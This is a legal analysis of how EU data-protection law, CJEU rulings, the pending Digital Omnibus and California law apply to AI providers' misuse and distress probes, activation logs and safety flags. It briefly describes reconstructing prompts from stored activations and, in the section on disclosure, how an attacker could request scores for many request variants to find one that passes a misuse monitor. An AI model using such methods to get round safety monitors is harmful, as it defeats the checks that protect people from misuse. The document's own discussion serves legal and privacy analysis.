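A summary such as "user describes chest pain at night" fits millions of people, but "user is the only midwife on a small island and has been drinking at work" can identify someone without a name. In *EDPS v SRB*, the CJEU recalled an earlier case about an EU press release that described someone without naming them. The judges in that case considered whether readers could identify the person by combining the details with information on the internet. An auditor can combine the details in a summary with online information in the same way to identify a user.

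The classification can also change when the auditor passes a record on. Suppose the auditor sends a list of flags with exact times to a company whose staff use the chatbot. The auditor cannot identify anyone, but the company can match the times to employees using its own login records. Under *EDPS v SRB*, if the auditor cannot rule out that the recipient has the means to identify people, both the transfer and the recipient's later use of the list involve personal data.

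The provider will probably make the auditor promise not to identify anyone. That helps, but the Court's exception covers identification "prohibited by law", and a contractual promise may not qualify. Letting the auditor work only on the provider's premises, without the model's weights, would be stronger evidence because it removes the means of identification.

### Where inversion changes the answer

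If a provider can link an activation log to an account, the log is personal data even if no one could reconstruct any of the original text from it. Reconstruction matters once the link to the account is gone, because the text may contain a name, an address or a recognisable story.

Recovering the words still isn't the same as identifying the person. For an unlabelled activation log, the chance of identifying someone is:

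P(identify) = P(recover the text) × P(identify, given the text)

An auditor who perfectly reconstructs the message "My chest hurts at night" from activations still doesn't know who wrote it. But if the user signed the message or pasted in a letter from a hospital, the probability of identifying them from the reconstructed text may be close to 1.

A large log will almost certainly contain some messages of that kind. If each conversation has a 5% chance of containing enough to identify someone, and the conversations are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is:

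1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The auditor cannot tell which conversations these are without reconstructing them, so the practical course is to treat the whole log as personal data.

The law also takes account of cost. If a graphics processor rents for $3 an hour, the 15 hours estimated earlier for recovering a 1,000-token conversation would cost $45. That is hardly a disproportionate effort for someone investigating one person. Recovering a million such conversations would cost $45 million, so an auditor with no particular target is much less likely to try. The provider always has the weights, so it will find it harder than an outsider to argue that an unlinked activation log is anonymous.

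Whether a log counts as personal data can change even if its contents don't, because the test considers technological developments. For example, an auditor's archive of last-token activations could become personal data if researchers find an efficient way to recover whole prompts from them.

### The dispute over model weights

Regulators and scholars have already argued about whether a model's weights, as distinct from its activations, can be personal data. In July 2024, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a paper from the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, concluded that a language model does not store personal data.

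The paper uses the invented name Mia Müller, which a tokeniser splits into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts the model's weights so that "ller" becomes a likely continuation of "Mü" in some contexts. In the authority's view, this is a fact about language, not about a woman called Mia Müller. The weights mix patterns from the whole training set and don't point to a particular person as an IP address or an exam script does.

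Researchers have extracted personal details from models, but the authority argues that such attacks require considerable expertise, as well as access to the training data to confirm that the output is genuine. The effort may therefore be disproportionate, and some attacks may be illegal under German law. If the authority is correct, people have no right to demand corrections to the model itself, and a company can lawfully use a model even if its developer broke data-protection law when training it.

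Nolte and colleagues reply that models memorise some of their training data, and estimates of how much they memorise word for word range from 0.1% to 10%. They argue that if someone can extract personal data from a model by reasonable means, the model itself is personal data. Denmark's data-protection authority had compared models to statistical reports, but a user can't enter a person's name into a statistical report and get back facts about that person.

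Classifying model weights as personal data would be awkward in practice, because a developer might have to erase facts that it cannot reliably remove. In one experiment, researchers edited GPT-J, an open-weight model, to change its answer about the surname of the US president. The model gave the new answer to the test question but still gave the old one to a related question.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, took a position between these two in its Opinion 28/2024. It said that models trained on personal data are not automatically anonymous and that authorities must assess each one. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through prompts. Nolte and colleagues infer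 from this that most such models are personal data. That goes further than the opinion's case-by-case approach, though they are right that the standard is hard to meet.

### Why activations are a different case

The dispute is about people whose data a developer used to train the model. Activations from a live conversation relate to the user, and possibly to people the user mentions, so someone could accept every argument in the Hamburg paper and still conclude that an activation log is personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information accepts that people can have rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs.

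Several of the authority's arguments support the opposite conclusion for activations. Weights combine patterns from billions of texts, while the activations in a log come from one conversation. The authority also rejects comparing a model to encrypted text, because encryption gives every text its own coded version, which a key can turn back into the original, whereas no key can restore the training data. Activations are much closer to encrypted text, since different prompts almost always produce different activations and the model's weights can serve as the key. An attacker can also confirm a reconstruction without having the original text.

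Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored activations should get the same protection as text, citing their injectivity theorem and SIPIT, which recovers prompts in practice.

The argument supports treating complete activation logs like prompts, but it has some weaknesses as a statement of law. Under the GDPR, the test is whether anyone can identify a person. A prompt about boiling eggs may identify nobody, and then neither the prompt nor its activations would be personal data if the two are treated alike. Even if activations match only one prompt, that doesn't mean anyone can read the prompt from them. A document's hash is also practically unique to it, but nobody can recover the document from the hash except by guessing.

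The strength of the argument also depends on what was recorded, since SIPIT cannot recover a prompt from the final activation alone. The researchers state that they do not define a full model of an attacker, which leaves out the facts the legal test depends on: who holds the activations, what else that holder has and how much effort recovery would take.

The argument matters most for a provider that has deleted names and text but kept the activations, and might otherwise claim they are anonymous.

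### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is now considering changes to these rules. The European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. One amendment would have added three sentences to Article 4(1).

The first two sentences largely follow *EDPS v SRB*. Under them, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation could. The third sentence goes further and would have meant that information does not become personal data for its holder merely because a potential later recipient could identify the person. The auditor who sends flags to an employer would then not be handling personal data, although the employer would be.

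Under the proposal, the GDPR would still have covered a provider that held the key to pseudonymised data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* ("More AI training, less data protection"; Rudl, 2026) is therefore too broad in describing the proposal as taking pseudonymised data out of the GDPR. But the Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when such data stop being personal for certain organisations.

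The EDPB and the EDPS opposed both changes in a joint opinion in February 2026. In their view, the Commission should not decide what is no longer personal data, because this determines where data-protection law applies (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the new definition "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

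The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the new definition from its drafts that same month. Its June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), instead added Article 29a on pseudonymisation. The article says that pseudonymisation may prevent people other than the controller (the party that decides why and how to use the data) from identifying someone. Its rule for passing data on to others closely follows the CJEU's ruling. The table compares the texts, using the auditor from the earlier example.

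| Situation | *EDPS v SRB* | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider holds coded scores and the key | Personal data | Personal data | Personal data |
| The auditor holds the coded scores and cannot identify anyone | Not personal data for the auditor | Not personal data for the auditor | Not personal data for the auditor |
| The auditor sends them to an employer who can identify staff | Personal data for both the transfer and the employer's use | Personal data for the employer only | Personal data for both the transfer and the employer's use |

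The June draft also replaced the Commission's power to set criteria with an EDPB opinion on which techniques work and when pseudonymised data stop being personal for other people. The opinion could help AI providers if it covered activations, since the CJEU's test gives them little technical detail.

Some critics wanted the definition itself to change. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) welcomed an earlier draft's emphasis on what an organisation can do in practice to identify someone, but objected that this appeared only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that helps people interpret a law. The difference may be small for an auditor who cannot identify anyone, because the CJEU's ruling already applies. A binding provision would still give the auditor more certainty than a ruling that depends on the circumstances of each case.

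The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to White, it keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Rudl reports that Germany objected partly because there was no assessment of how the proposed changes to cookie rules would work in practice.

The European Parliament does not yet have a position. For *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members had proposed on data protection and online tracking. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. It can begin negotiating a final text with the Council only after that, so the package will miss the end-of-2026 deadline set by EU leaders. Until a new law takes effect, the current Article 4(1) and the CJEU's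 rulings continue to apply.

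## What EU law requires of those who monitor

Suppose a provider runs a cyber-misuse probe on a chatbot available in the EU. It stores every score with the user's account for a year and suspends accounts that are flagged several times. The scores are personal data because the provider can link each one to a person. The GDPR therefore applies to everything the provider does with them, even if the provider is based in the United States.

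### Finding a lawful basis

The provider needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6(1) of the GDPR. Relying on consent would defeat the purpose of monitoring, because someone planning an attack could refuse it. The contract with the user is also a doubtful basis. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook combining its users' data with data from other websites, the CJEU held that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Monitoring may fail that test, because a chatbot can answer a question without scoring it for misuse.

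The most likely basis is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f), which has a three-step test:

1. The provider pursues a lawful and genuine interest.
2. It needs the data for that interest, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The users' interests and rights do not outweigh the provider's interest. They weigh more heavily if the users are children.

A provider's interest in preventing attacks through its own product should count as legitimate. The GDPR's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests, and the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks. However, the Court of Justice held in *Meta* that a commercial company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with law enforcement to detect crimes, because that is unrelated to its business. A provider that reports a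 user who seems about to kill someone could rely on another legal basis, the protection of vital interests, but it would struggle to justify scoring everyone's conversations on the ground that the police might find the scores useful.

At the second step, the provider has to justify scoring, storing and linking separately. A probe that passes only suspicious messages to a text monitor may well be the least intrusive way to check traffic. To keep the scores for a year, the provider needs another reason, such as catching people who spread an attack over many conversations. That reason is weak if old scores have never helped to catch anyone.

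The third step depends heavily on what happens after a flag. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations a day, fewer than one flag in a hundred was correct. Most users would lose little if a flag only triggered a second automated check. But if every flag closed an account, people would lose their accounts over about 10,000 harmless conversations a day, and the provider would almost certainly fail the test.

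Users can also object to the processing under Article 21. The provider must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the user's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. It could probably show such grounds for detecting serious attacks, but not for measuring how often users seem annoyed.

### Reusing safety scores

Under Article 5(1)(b), the provider must state its purposes when it collects the data and may not later use the data for anything incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists five factors for deciding whether a new use is compatible: the link between the old and new purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. The provider can skip this test if the user consents or a suitable law authorises the new use.

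In *Digi* (2022), the CJEU applied the compatibility test to technical maintenance. A Hungarian internet and television provider copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault, then kept the database for almost 18 months, until an ethical hacker got in. The court held that testing and fixing errors could be compatible with the original purpose of serving customers. Keeping the database after the tests was a separate breach, because the company no longer needed it.

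By that reasoning, a provider could probably use wrongly flagged conversations to correct its misuse probe if it deleted them afterwards. Using them to make the chatbot's jokes funnier would be much harder to defend as compatible with the original purpose. To do so, the provider would need consent or another proper justification, and would have to tell users about the new purpose first.

Using the scores for advertising fails on almost every factor. A user whose conversation gets a high cyber-misuse score doesn't expect to see advertisements for security software or legal services as a result. In *Meta*, the Court held that users of a free social network could not reasonably expect the company to personalise advertising with their data without consent. That reasoning applies more strongly to a score the company created only to detect wrongdoing.

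Using flags to assess employees could do the most damage. The security analyst in the earlier example exceeded the threshold more than once a day by asking ordinary work questions, so an employer who counted flags in appraisals would penalise the analyst for doing the job. The employer could not easily rely on consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. The AI Act also lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk, so further duties will apply once those rules take effect.

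The GDPR treats scientific research more favourably, presuming that it is compatible with the purpose for which the data were originally collected if suitable safeguards are in place. A provider might therefore describe experiments on old scores as safety research. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, would make it harder to rely on that label alone. It describes scientific research as autonomous and independent work with verifiable and transparent results, and its recitals warn against relying only on what the company calls the work.

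### Keeping less, and correcting what remains

Data minimisation, under Article 5(1)(c), means collecting only what the purpose requires. If the provider needs one score per conversation to find repeat offenders, it should not also store a score for every token. If it can act on "flagged" or "not flagged", it may not need the exact score either.

Article 5(1)(e) of the GDPR allows personal data to be kept only as long as its purpose requires, but sets no number of days. Following an industry standard is not enough to justify a retention period. The German credit agency SCHUFA used to keep records of people's release from debt after insolvency for three years, following a code of conduct for credit agencies, although the public register deleted them after six months. In 2023 the CJEU ruled that SCHUFA could not keep them longer than the register did. A provider that keeps safety scores for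 seven years would likewise have to show why it needs them for that long, which is harder once it has deleted the conversations they were based on.

Personal data must also be accurate, and users can demand corrections under Article 16. This right clearly covers some errors, such as a software fault that attaches one user's score to another user's conversation. A false positive is harder to challenge, because the provider can reply that the probe really did output 0.93. *Nowak*, the exam case, offers some support for that reply. The Court said that candidates cannot use the right to correction to change wrong answers, since the script accurately records what they knew.

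The reply is less convincing for the flag, because "cyber misuse" beside someone's name suggests that they misused the service. If they did not, the record is misleading for its purpose. The provider could keep the score for testing the probe and remove the flag from the account. Article 16 also lets people add a statement to incomplete data, so a user could at least ask for a note explaining that the conversation was about a Dungeons & Dragons monster.

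### Telling users

When the provider collects a conversation, Article 13 requires it to tell the user why it will use the data, on what legal basis, who will receive the data and how long it will be kept. The provider must also mention the right to object. Article 13 does not require the word "probe", so "we check conversations for misuse" may be enough for a misuse monitor. That sentence would not cover a probe for distress, which has a different purpose.

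Constantin applies this duty to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations. Under the SRB ruling, the duty does not depend on whether the recipient can identify the users, so OpenAI must tell users about human reviewers even if it removes usernames first. A provider that sends coded scores to an outside auditor must likewise tell users about the auditor.

### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. EU regulators have published nine criteria for identifying such processing and say that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. The misuse probe meets at least five, because it scores people, monitors them systematically, works on a large scale, uses new technology and can stop someone from using a service.

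The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and set out the risks and the measures to address them. This provider would need to measure false positives among different groups of users, test what someone could reconstruct from any stored activations and decide who can review a flag. If a high risk remains, the provider must consult the data-protection authority before it begins processing. It does not have to publish the assessment, so users may never see it.

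National authorities keep their own lists of processing that needs an assessment. Under the May draft, the EDPB would replace these with one EU-wide list and publish a common template. If the list named activation monitoring, providers could no longer dispute whether they needed an assessment.

### A business customer in between

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. When a clinic builds a symptom checker on a provider's model, each party's role depends on the task.

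| Task | Clinic | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the patient's question | Controller | Processor |
| Running a probe that the clinic ordered, to catch dangerous advice | Controller | Processor |
| Running a misuse probe to enforce the provider's own usage policy | Usually no role in the decision | Controller |
| Using the patient's messages to improve the provider's probe | Controller for any decision to share them | Controller |

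Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a provider that decides the purposes and means of processing is treated as a controller for that processing, even if its contract calls it a processor.

The change of role creates a problem with medical data. EU law lets the clinic use health data to provide care, under professional secrecy. A provider that scans the same messages for hacking is not providing care, so it would need another exception. It would also have to tell the patients about the monitoring. It may not know who they are or how to reach them, so in practice it would have to ask the clinic to pass on a notice.

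A provider can be a controller even if it does not receive the monitoring results. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the CJEU held that a business running a Facebook fan page was jointly responsible with Facebook for the visitor data behind the page's statistics. The business saw only anonymous totals, but it had helped choose what Facebook measured. If OpenAI chooses, for its own safety purposes, what Private Safety Processing detects, it could likewise be a controller, perhaps jointly with the customer, even though only the customer receives the full alerts.

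The May draft would also extend the duty of data protection by design to processors, as far as it relates to their own obligations. A provider could then itself be responsible if it offered clinics a monitor that stored every activation by default.

### When a score reveals health or religion

Article 9 generally prohibits using data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, or data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation. Legitimate interests are not among its exceptions, so a provider whose scores fall under Article 9 needs one of those exceptions as well as a lawful basis.

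In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the CJEU extended this protection to facts that someone can deduce. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive by itself, but readers could use it to work out the official's sexual orientation, so the Court held that publishing it was processing sensitive data.

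*Meta* went further. It held that visits to a dating site or a political party's site could reveal sensitive facts once Facebook linked the visits to an account, whether or not the facts were true or Facebook was trying to find them out. It also held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together without separating them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

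*Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned whether data counts as health data when the conclusions drawn from it are uncertain. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon. The court's Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges rule, thought the orders were not health data because they supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions. A customer might be buying for someone else. The judges disagreed and held that the orders were health data even if there was only a certain degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer.

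#### Distress probes

A probe trained to detect suicidal thoughts produces health data on any of these readings, since its purpose is to estimate someone's mental health. A probe for mild frustration with the chatbot probably doesn't. Most distress probes will fall in between, and their threshold matters because "acute distress" beside an account name suggests illness more strongly than "seems upset".

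The obvious exception for a distress probe is explicit consent, but the people most at risk might refuse. Another exception covers vital interests, but only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and an adult who is typing messages can normally consent. EU or national law can also permit such processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A specific law of that kind would be a sounder basis for suicide detection than consent given by ticking a box at sign-up.

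#### Misuse scores that correlate with a trait

A misuse probe is not designed to detect religion or illness, but its flags may be more common in some groups. How much a flag reveals depends on the group's size and the difference in rates:

P(trait | flag) = P(flag | trait) × P(trait) / P(flag)

Suppose 10% of users belong to a particular religion, and a probe for extremism wrongly flags 3% of them and 1% of everyone else, because they discuss scripture more often. The probability that a flagged user belongs to the religion is:

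0.03 × 0.10 / (0.03 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) = 0.25

A flag therefore raises the probability from 10% to 25%, so someone who guessed the user's religion from it would usually be wrong. But if 5% of users have diabetes, and a probe for poisoning flags 20% of them for asking about insulin doses and only 0.2% of other users, the same calculation gives a probability of about 84% that a flagged user has diabetes.

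The second score looks much like the pharmacy orders in *Lindenapotheke*. The first is harder to classify, because the CJEU has not said how probable the inference must be. A strict reading of *OT* might include it, since sensitive information could be deduced from it. But the same is true of a user's surname or postcode, and treating all such data as sensitive would make Article 9 almost limitless.

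Under the narrower reading, whether data is sensitive depends on what the holder uses it for. The EDPB took this approach in its 2021 guidelines on social media advertising, where it said that holding large amounts of data from which someone could infer sensitive facts does not automatically trigger Article 9. Convention 108+, a Council of Europe treaty on data protection, similarly protects personal data processed "for the information they reveal" about matters such as health or religion. On this view, a payroll list of surnames is not sensitive unless someone uses it to guess people's ethnic origin.

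The narrower reading seems more workable for an extremism score that the provider uses only to find extremists. It is less persuasive for the score's label and explanation. If the provider stores "asked repeatedly about insulin doses" beside the flag, the note reveals something about health, whatever the provider meant to do with it.

The narrower reading is also difficult to apply to activation logs. *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Barberá and Popa-Fabre, 2025), a report for the Council of Europe committee that oversees the treaty, warns that sensitive information may be extracted or generated without the controller knowing. Under *Meta*, it is no defence that the controller did not intend this. A log of a million conversations will contain information about many people's illnesses and political opinions, and a provider that stores it without separating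 out the sensitive data should expect Article 9 to cover the whole log.

### Suspending an account after a flag

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person must still be able to reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

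In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the outcome properly, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

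The table applies the ruling to flags from a misuse probe.

| What happens after the flag | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| The chatbot refuses one message | Probably not, because the effect is too small |
| Software closes a paid account | Yes, because it ends a contract |
| An employee approves every closure without reading the conversation | Yes, in substance |
| An employee reads the conversation and can reject the flag | No |
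| An employer receives the score and always withdraws a tool the worker needs | Probably, and the provider's score may itself be the decision |

A Dutch case shows how closely courts examine human involvement in automated decisions. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that four Uber drivers lost their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not proved that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

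Whether a provider has too many flags for people to read depends on the design of its monitor. If a review takes five minutes, the roughly 10,100 daily flags in the earlier example would take 105 people working eight-hour days. A second automated check would leave 184 flags, which two people could read. The provider could therefore keep automatic refusals for single messages and require a human decision before it closes an account.

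Automated decisions may not use special category data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for substantial public interest. A provider would have to meet this condition too before automatically restricting the accounts of users whom a probe had classified as suicidal.

### What a user who asks would receive

Under Article 15, anyone can ask a company for a copy of their personal data. In a 2023 case about the credit agency CRIF, the CJEU said that the copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly. For a monitored chatbot user, that would mean something like this:

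| Record | What the user should receive |
|---|---|
| Score | The number, the date, the conversation and what the probe was meant to detect |
| Flag | The category, the severity and what happened as a result |
| Summary or explanation | The text itself, apart from parts that would harm someone else's rights |
| Activation log | At least a clear description; the right to a copy also seems to cover the vectors |
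| Deleted score | Nothing, since the provider no longer holds it |

The rule that a copy of personal data must be faithful and intelligible is hard to apply to activations. At 5,120 numbers per token, one layer's activations for a 1,000-token conversation contain 5.12 million numbers. A user could not make sense of a faithful copy of these, and an intelligible description would not be a copy. The provider could send a description first, then the numbers if the user still wanted them. It might object that the numbers would help competitors reproduce its model, and under Article 15(4), providing a copy must not harm the rights of others, which include trade secrets. The provider could avoid these problems by not storing activations.

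The user can also find out whether anyone opened the record. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his account. The CJEU held that he was entitled to know when and why staff had consulted his data, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights. A provider would therefore have to disclose part of its access log to users who asked about their own records.

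#### The explanation

If the score amounts to an automated decision, the user can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she could not afford it. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data to reach that result. Sending her the formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough.

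This type of explanation suits probes well, because the provider can remove one sentence from the conversation, run the text through the model again and see whether the score changes. For the billing-ledger attack described earlier, the provider might explain that the score was low until the user asked to make the ledger unrecoverable. For the person asking about emergency exits and a food delivery, the provider would explain that the word "emergency" caused the flag. Both sides would then see that the probe had made a mistake, which they could not tell from the list of 5,120 weights.

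Such an explanation gives the user something to dispute, though it is imperfect. Removing a sentence shows what the score depended on but not what the probe has learned to recognise, and removing two sentences together might have an effect that removing either alone does not.

#### The risk of helping attackers

Providers can reasonably object that disclosing scores would help people evade the monitor. An attacker could send 500 versions of a harmful request, ask for all 500 scores and see which version came closest to passing. The law gives providers up to a month to reply, which slows this down, but a single reply could still contain all 500 scores.

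The objection supports withholding some details about a flag, but not its existence, because a user who has lost an account already knows that something went wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court also held that a company claiming that a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against that right. The same procedure could protect a probe's weights and threshold.

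Exact scores remain difficult to disclose safely, because a faithful copy should not replace 0.79 with "medium". A provider that stored only broad bands from the start could disclose them in full and would give an attacker much less useful information. It would also hold less data about everyone else.

### Confidential communications and emotion recognition

Two other EU laws largely do not cover text chatbots, though they might seem to prohibit activation monitoring. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive forbids anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise monitoring communications without the users' consent, unless a law allows it. Since 2020 this has applied to messaging and email services as well as telephone companies. In 2021 the EU had to pass a temporary exemption so that those services could keep voluntarily scanning for child sexual abuse material.

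However, the definition of a messaging service requires an exchange between people. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain is writing to a machine, and the company that runs it is the intended recipient of the text. The directive would be much more relevant to an assistant inside a messaging app that reads what two friends write to each other, or to a group chat between several people and a chatbot. A misuse probe there would check private messages between people, and the provider would probably need everyone's consent.

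Article 5(3) separately covers reading information from a user's device. It does not normally affect a probe on the provider's servers, but it could apply to a model that runs on a phone and sends probe scores back to the provider.

The AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of moving, and the European Commission's guidelines apply this limit to the prohibition too. Under the guidelines, the prohibition covers inferring emotions from how a person types on a keyboard but not from what they write, so it probably doesn't cover an employer's distress probe that works only from written text.

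An employer may not use a microphone to detect that a worker sounds miserable, but, oddly, the prohibition does not cover using a probe to infer the same thing from the worker's messages. This distinction is defensible where the text conveys little beyond its words, but harder to defend for activations, which can reveal things the writer never stated.

Some voice assistants use models that process speech directly, so the models' activations reflect tone of voice as well as words. A stress probe on such a model may be using biometric data even if its developer labelled the training examples from written transcripts. To avoid breaching the prohibition in a workplace, the operator could convert the speech to text first and run the probe on a model that receives only the text.

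### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The EU's pending Digital Omnibus would amend several of these duties. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the Council's May draft, which the member states' October 2026 position has replaced.

| Duty | Now | Commission's proposal | Council's May draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access requests | A company can refuse if a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive | It could also refuse if the user has a purpose other than data protection | It could refuse if it shows that the user has an abusive intention |
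| Automated decisions | If a human could decide equally well, this counts against automation being necessary for a contract | A human alternative would no longer make automation unnecessary | The same, according to a recital, but the right not to be subject to such decisions remains |
| Sensitive data | No special exception for AI | An exception for incidental, leftover data in developing and operating AI | The same exception, with stricter conditions and not for data from users' prompts |

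The change to access requests would matter most to someone challenging a flag. At present, people do not have to give a reason for requesting their data. In a 2023 case, the CJEU held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted to use them to sue the dentist. Under the Commission's proposal, a provider might refuse a banned user who wanted to see a score before going to court.

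Workers have already used access requests in this way. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four past workplace cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked how the company's systems matched, paid and rated them, and in 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to disclose some of the information. The researchers conclude that similar claims would become harder under the proposed rules, because the employer holds the evidence and could dispute the worker's reason for wanting it. They also think Uber would have had a stronger case for closing accounts automatically.

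EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that the proposal would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and profiling. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, raises similar objections. Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that new legal uncertainty would burden small companies more than large ones with strong legal departments. The Commission presents the package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

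The Council's May draft deals better with the risk of abuse. Under it, a provider could refuse someone who sent hundreds of near-identical requests only to cause harm, or who offered to withdraw a request in exchange for money. But its examples of abuse also include a request intended to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a provider might try to apply this to requests connected with an ordinary lawsuit. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October position also makes unfounded or excessive requests easier to refuse, but that the Council's press release does not specify how much easier.

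The member states seem to have changed course on automated decisions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 unchanged, but by May the draft had rewritten the article again. If the provision on human alternatives became law, a provider could more easily argue that it needed automatic suspensions to run its service, but it would still have to let the user contest them before a human.

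The exception for sensitive data would do little to help monitors. According to Cornelißen, the October version covers sensitive data that remain in training material although the company did not deliberately collect them. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council of the EU stated in May that the exception should not cover sensitive data collected through prompts while an AI system is in use, or sensitive data that the company needs for its purpose, and either limit would exclude a distress probe.

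The most disputed change is a new Article 88bis, which would state that companies may develop and operate AI systems on the lawful basis of legitimate interests. noyb's *AI*, a statement published two days after the member states agreed their position, calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would generally override users' rights. Cornelißen reads the article more narrowly, because the balancing test is part of the legitimate interests basis and would still apply. The Council also wants all AI processing to be subject to safeguards and the right to object, which noyb says would apply anyway.

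Cornelißen's reading fits the legal text better, but noyb has a point about how the law would work in practice. A provider that ran a probe could cite the new article for the first step of the test, which would leave it less to prove, but it would still have to show that it needed to keep each score and that users' interests did not outweigh its own. A user who disagreed would have to object, complain or sue.

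A less noticed amendment would relax the rules on reporting data breaches. Companies must now report a breach to the authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the October position, Cornelißen writes, they would have 96 hours and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. If someone stole an activation log, the provider might decide that files full of numbers posed little danger and not report the theft. The reconstruction attacks described earlier show why that would be a mistake, at least when the thief also has the model's weights.

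## How the United States, the United Kingdom and other countries treat inferences

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so a user's rights over a provider's scores depend largely on the state they live in. Californians have some of the strongest rights. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives them rights over the personal information that larger businesses hold, and its definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences.

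### Inferences under California law

The CCPA covers inferences that a business draws from other personal information "to create a profile about a consumer", including their behaviour, attitudes and psychological trends. A California legislator asked whether people could see inferences that a company had made internally, and Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded in *Opinion No. 20-303* that they could. Bonta is California's Attorney General, whose opinions carry weight with courts but do not bind them.

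Bonta and Lee set two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from the kinds of information the act lists, which include almost anything a user might type. It must also use the inference to predict something about the person. A shop that works out a customer's nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes the postcode does not meet the second condition.

A score that stops one reply and then disappears is like that postcode, but a distress score that the provider keeps with an account is different because it estimates something about the user. A stored misuse score probably meets the condition too if the provider uses it to find likely repeat offenders. Arguing that the score only records what someone did and predicts nothing would not help the provider much, because inferences are just one example on the act's list, and the act's general definition covers any information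 that a business could reasonably link to a particular person.

The legislator had also suggested that companies generate inferences rather than collect them. Bonta and Lee rejected this because the right to know covers information collected *about* a person. The right to delete is narrower because, under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), it covers only information that the business collected *from* the person. A user might therefore have the right to delete a conversation and to read the resulting score, but not to delete the score.

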